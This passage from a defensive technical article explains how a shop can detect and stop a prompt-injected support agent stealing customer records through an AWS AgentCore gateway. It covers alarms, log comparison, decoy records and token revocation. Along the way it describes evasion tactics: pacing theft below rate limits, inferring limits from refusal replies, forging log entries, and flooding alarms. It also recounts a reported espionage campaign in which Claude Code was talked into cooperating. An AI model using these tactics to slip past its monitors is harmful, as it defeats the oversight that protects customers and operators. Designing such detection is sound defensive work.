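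The gateway's application logs contain the requests themselves, once the shop has set up storage for the logs. An entry can include the tool's name and arguments, so these logs would show a request for 1,000 records instead of 50. Entries can also include the responses, in which case a log of the theft would hold a second copy of every stolen record, and the shop would have to guard the log as carefully as the database.

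The caller's identity is in CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log. The sample events in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* include the tool, the status code, the caller's network address and the token's sub claim, which identifies its subject. But CloudTrail redacts the arguments to the tool. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains that CloudTrail records calls to the gateway only if the customer turns on "data events", which cost extra.

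| Question | Metrics | Application logs | CloudTrail data events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which user or agent called? | No | Not in AWS's sample entries | The sub claim |
| Which tool? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With what arguments? | No | Yes | Redacted |
| Did the gateway refuse? | Total refusals | In the linked trace data | The status code |

If the agent has exchanged a user's token, `sub` identifies the user, so the shop also needs a claim such as `azp` to identify the agent. AWS's sample event doesn't include `azp`, so the shop should check whether its own events do.

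To find out who asked for 1,000 records, an investigator has to match an application log entry to a CloudTrail event, which should be possible because both contain a request ID. AgentCore puts its errors inside the response data, so searching CloudTrail's usual top-level error fields won't find refusals.

CloudTrail records some changes to the gateway by default, such as deleting it or altering a target. An alert on these changes could reveal an agent that has obtained an administrator's credentials. AWS's list of recorded changes doesn't include changes to rate limits, so the shop should change a limit and check whether CloudTrail records it.

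### Setting the alarm

AWS's example alarm adds up server errors over five minutes and sends a notification if there are more than five. Its description is "Alarm when error rate exceeds 5%", but the alarm checks a count, not a percentage. If a gateway handled 10,000 requests in five minutes, six errors would trigger the alarm at an error rate of 0.06%. An alarm based on the true rate would need to divide the errors by the Invocations metric.

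The shop could adapt the example to watch Throttles for the customer search, and set the alarm to go off after three consecutive minutes with more than 20 refusals each. A script that attempts 600 requests a minute gets 570 refusals in the first minute and 590 in each later minute, so it would cross the threshold. The shop should first send a test burst to confirm that refusals under its own rate limit count towards Throttles.

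The cost of waiting for the alarm follows from the token bucket's bound. If each request returns at most s records and the gateway stops the agent T minutes after its first request, the loss L satisfies

L ≤ s(B + rT)

This alarm can take about five minutes to go off. The theft may start partway through a minute, the metric has to exceed the threshold in each of the next three minutes, and the last batch of data takes up to a minute to arrive. If the alarm then sets the caller's rate to zero automatically, the change takes up to another 30 seconds to take effect.

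| Response to the alarm | Time until the agent stops | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | 5.5 minutes | 3,750 |
| An engineer acts promptly | 15 minutes | 8,500 |
| An engineer acts after waking up | 2 hours | 61,000 |
| Nobody acts | 178 minutes | 90,000 |

These figures assume that the bucket holds 20 permits. Kamino's test suggested that it holds six minutes' worth, which is 60 permits. In that case, each of the first three rows would increase by 2,000 records, and the theft would finish four minutes sooner.

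An alarm on any volume deletion wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, but it could have helped PocketOS start its recovery sooner.

### Refusals without an attack

An agent that receives a 429 usually tries again, and several agents doing this together can look like an attack. nCube Labs, a team that runs agents on OpenClaw, describes this problem in *From 429s to Guardrails*. Its workers retried independently at similar intervals, so their requests kept colliding and failing, which starved more important tasks. To fix this, the team first turned off the regular background check-ins of most of its agents. This is one team's informal account, but the mechanism is easy to illustrate. If five copies of the shop's agent find the bucket empty and each tries a lookup three times, they produce 15 refusals within a few seconds.

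The alarm's threshold of 20 allows for this, and requiring three consecutive minutes excludes most short bursts. If the shop also keeps its in-process limit slightly below the gateway's, a long run of refusals is much stronger evidence of a direct call.

Refusals also help the attacker. AgentCore's 429 reply identifies the limit and suggests how long to wait, which lets a script work out the refill rate. In Kamino's test, a limit of two requests a minute produced a suggested wait of 30 seconds. After one or two refusals, a careful attacker can slow down enough to avoid triggering the alarm.

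### Theft below the limit

The thief sends five requests a minute, which uses permits more slowly than the bucket refills. As long as the shop's other lookups don't use up the rest, the gateway never refuses a request and Throttles stays at zero. At this rate, the thief collects all 90,000 records in six hours.

A quota of 500 requests a day would limit the loss to 25,000 records a day and leave more room for busy days than the quota of 300 considered earlier. The thief would reach the quota after 100 minutes and wouldn't finish until the fourth day. Reaching the quota should raise an alert. AgentCore's rate limits can't enforce a daily quota, but the shop could enforce one in a service between the gateway and the API.

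An alarm on request volume could detect the theft sooner. If the shop makes at most 300 lookups on its busiest day, all within ten working hours, it averages at most 30 an hour that day. An alarm set at 60 an hour would go off 12 minutes into the theft, or sooner if the agent was also serving customers, with at most 3,000 records taken. A more patient thief could make 20 requests an hour around the clock, or 480 a day, and finish in 90 hours. If the shop made few lookups of its own, traffic would stay below both the alarm threshold and the quota.

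The shop would be more likely to notice this thief if it looked at more than the total number of lookups. Twenty lookups an hour are normal on a weekday afternoon but odd at three in the morning, when no tickets are arriving. Lookups per ticket are also more informative than lookups per hour, because both tickets and lookups rise on a busy day. A thief copying a database will often request its pages in order, which an agent answering tickets has no reason to do. The gateway's application logs contain the arguments needed to spot this pattern.

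The shop could also plant decoy records for made-up customers that no ticket would mention. With one decoy in every 1,000 records, a thief who copies the pages in order retrieves one within the first 20 requests, however slowly the thief sends them. The shop would have to scan responses for decoys and make sure that ordinary searches rarely return them.

*7 Types of Malicious AI Traffic to Watch Out For* (Doerrfeld, 2026) lists similar signs for Zuplo's customers, including bulk retrieval of records, unusual sequences of tool calls, and valid keys used from unfamiliar addresses. The list draws on OWASP and industry advice rather than measured detection rates. An unfamiliar address is good evidence that someone has stolen the agent's token, but checking addresses won't catch a script in the agent's own sandbox, because the script has the same address as the agent.

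The shop has to decide what counts as normal for each thing it measures. Microsoft recommends that operators continually measure traffic, enforce limits, learn from the results and adapt. But if software adjusts the alarm threshold automatically, a thief can raise the volume a little each day until theft looks normal, so a person should approve any increase in the threshold.

### The speed of an AI-run attack

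Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports request rates from one attack. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. At its peak, the activity included thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second.

The group's members ran Claude Code themselves rather than hijacking someone else's deployed agent by prompt injection. They got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The rates therefore show how fast an agent can work for an attacker, but not how a hijacked support agent usually behaves.

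At two requests a second, the shop's gateway would refuse about 110 requests every minute, and the alarm on Throttles would go off. Anthropic took the speed as proof that the model was working largely by itself, with people supervising. PC Gamer reports scepticism about Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Even if the estimate is right, speed is a less useful test for the shop because its agent is always a program, and a fast burst may come from a busy agent as well as a hijacked one.

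Other details of the campaign support the use of alarms that add up activity over hours. Anthropic says that the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that the group's software had split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. The slow thief in the shop example would need about as many hours as Claude did.

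### Comparing three logs

The shop may have three records of each customer lookup. Its own program can write one when it runs the search function, the gateway writes another, and the company that owns the API may provide a third. If some are missing, the shop may be able to infer which route the request took. This inference is based on how the system is connected, not on tests with hijacked agents.

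| Program's log | Gateway's log | API's log | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer's function made the call |
| No | Yes | Yes | A script called the gateway directly |
| No | No | Yes | A call went around the gateway, or somebody else has the key |
| Yes | No | Yes | The function itself isn't using the gateway |
| Yes | Yes | No | The gateway refused the call, or the call failed on the way |

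The comparison works even when the theft is slow. Every five minutes, a script making five requests a minute adds 25 entries with no counterpart in the program's log to the gateway's log. If the shop compared the logs every five minutes, allowing two minutes for late entries, it would discover the theft within seven minutes, after about 35 requests and 1,750 records.

If a call appears only in the API's log, blocking the agent at the gateway won't stop more of them, so the shop has to cancel the API key instead. The provider may publish only a daily total, but that can be enough to reveal these calls. If the gateway forwarded 300 requests and the provider counted 2,100, 1,800 arrived by another route. The cause might be innocent, such as a forgotten script on a developer's laptop, but that script shouldn't have the key either.

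Matching individual calls is more precise than comparing totals. The program could attach a unique ID to each call and write the same ID in its log. CloudTrail's sample event also has a downstreamRequestIds field, which appears to hold IDs from the service behind the gateway. If the provider records those IDs, the shop can match the gateway's calls to the provider's one by one.

Retries can create false mismatches. If the program logs one line per lookup and a software library automatically retries the request twice, the gateway will have two extra entries. The program should therefore log every attempt.

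An attacker whose script can write to the program's log can also hide a mismatch by adding a false entry for each direct call. Sending entries straight to another server stops the script from editing old entries, but the script may still be able to send false new ones. The log is more trustworthy if the software that runs the search function is outside the sandbox where the agent runs its scripts.

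A hijacked agent that uses the developer's function leaves matching entries in all three logs, so only its volume or its choice of records can reveal it. The Cowork upload would also have been hard to catch, because it looked like a normal call to an approved domain and the API recorded it under the attacker's account.

### A hundred false alarms

Hijackings are rare, so even an accurate alarm will mostly flag sessions that weren't hijacked. Suppose 5 of 10,000 sessions are hijacked, and an alarm catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag four hijacked sessions and about 100 normal ones, and miss one hijacked session.

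More generally, let p be the share of sessions that are hijacked, d the share of those that the alarm catches, and f the share of innocent sessions that it flags. The probability that an alarm is true is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

With these numbers, only about one alarm in 26 (3.8%) is true. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each alarm, all 104 take more than 17 hours. An engineer who finds 25 false alarms for every true one may also start closing alarms without checking them.

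Catching more of the hijacked sessions barely changes the share of alarms that are true. Even with d at 100%, only five of 105 alarms would be true. The shop has to reduce f instead, and f would have to fall to about 0.04% for half the alarms to be true.

Requiring two signals at once is one way to do that. If an alarm on volume and an alarm on mismatched logs each had the rates above and were independent, both would fire on about one innocent session and 3.2 of the five hijacked ones. About three-quarters of the sessions flagged by both would be real hijackings, but the shop would miss more hijackings. But real signals are seldom independent. For example, when the API is slow, retries can raise the volume and create mismatches in the same sessions.

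### Slowing, blocking and revoking

With so many false alarms, the shop shouldn't revoke a token every time one signal goes off. A notification is the mildest response, but the theft continues until somebody reads it. Slowing the agent is a useful middle course. If an engineer takes an hour to respond, an agent limited to ten requests a minute can take another 30,000 records. If the alarm lowers the limit to one request a minute, the agent can take about 3,000, and a genuine ticket that needs five lookups still gets an answer within several minutes.

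The program that lowers the limit needs permission to change the gateway's settings, so it has to run where the agent can't reach it. The metrics don't show which caller to slow, so the program also has to look up the sub claim in CloudTrail or count refusals per caller from the start.

When there is stronger evidence, such as a run of direct calls confirmed by the logs, the shop can block the caller and revoke its token. It should do both, because revocation may not take effect at once. A gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires, and the token in AWS's sample event is valid for an hour. Setting the caller's rate limit to zero takes effect sooner but can fail open, so the shop should also deny the caller in its access policy. It must also cancel any secret the agent uses to get new tokens.

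Attackers can also use automatic responses to cause an outage. If all the shop's tickets go through one agent with one token, an attacker needs only one ticket with a successful injection to make the agent send a burst of requests. The alarm then revokes the token, and every customer loses service. The attacker gets no records but can repeat the attack whenever the shop restores the agent. Giving each run its own short-lived token, as V7 does, would let the shop stop one run without affecting the rest.

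Some alarms can be triggered without an injection, because anyone who can reach the gateway can send requests with invalid tokens. AWS's sample event for such a request lists the caller as "anonymous" and contains no sub claim. If the shop shut down the gateway whenever UserErrors rose, a stranger could trigger the shutdown. An automatic block should therefore apply only to an identity the gateway has verified, and a flood of invalid tokens should lead to a notification or a firewall rule against the sending address.

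An attacker can also use such a flood to hide a theft, setting off hundreds of alarms while a script copies records at five a minute. The shop can group alarms by cause, so a thousand invalid tokens produce one message, and send mismatches between the logs to a separate queue.
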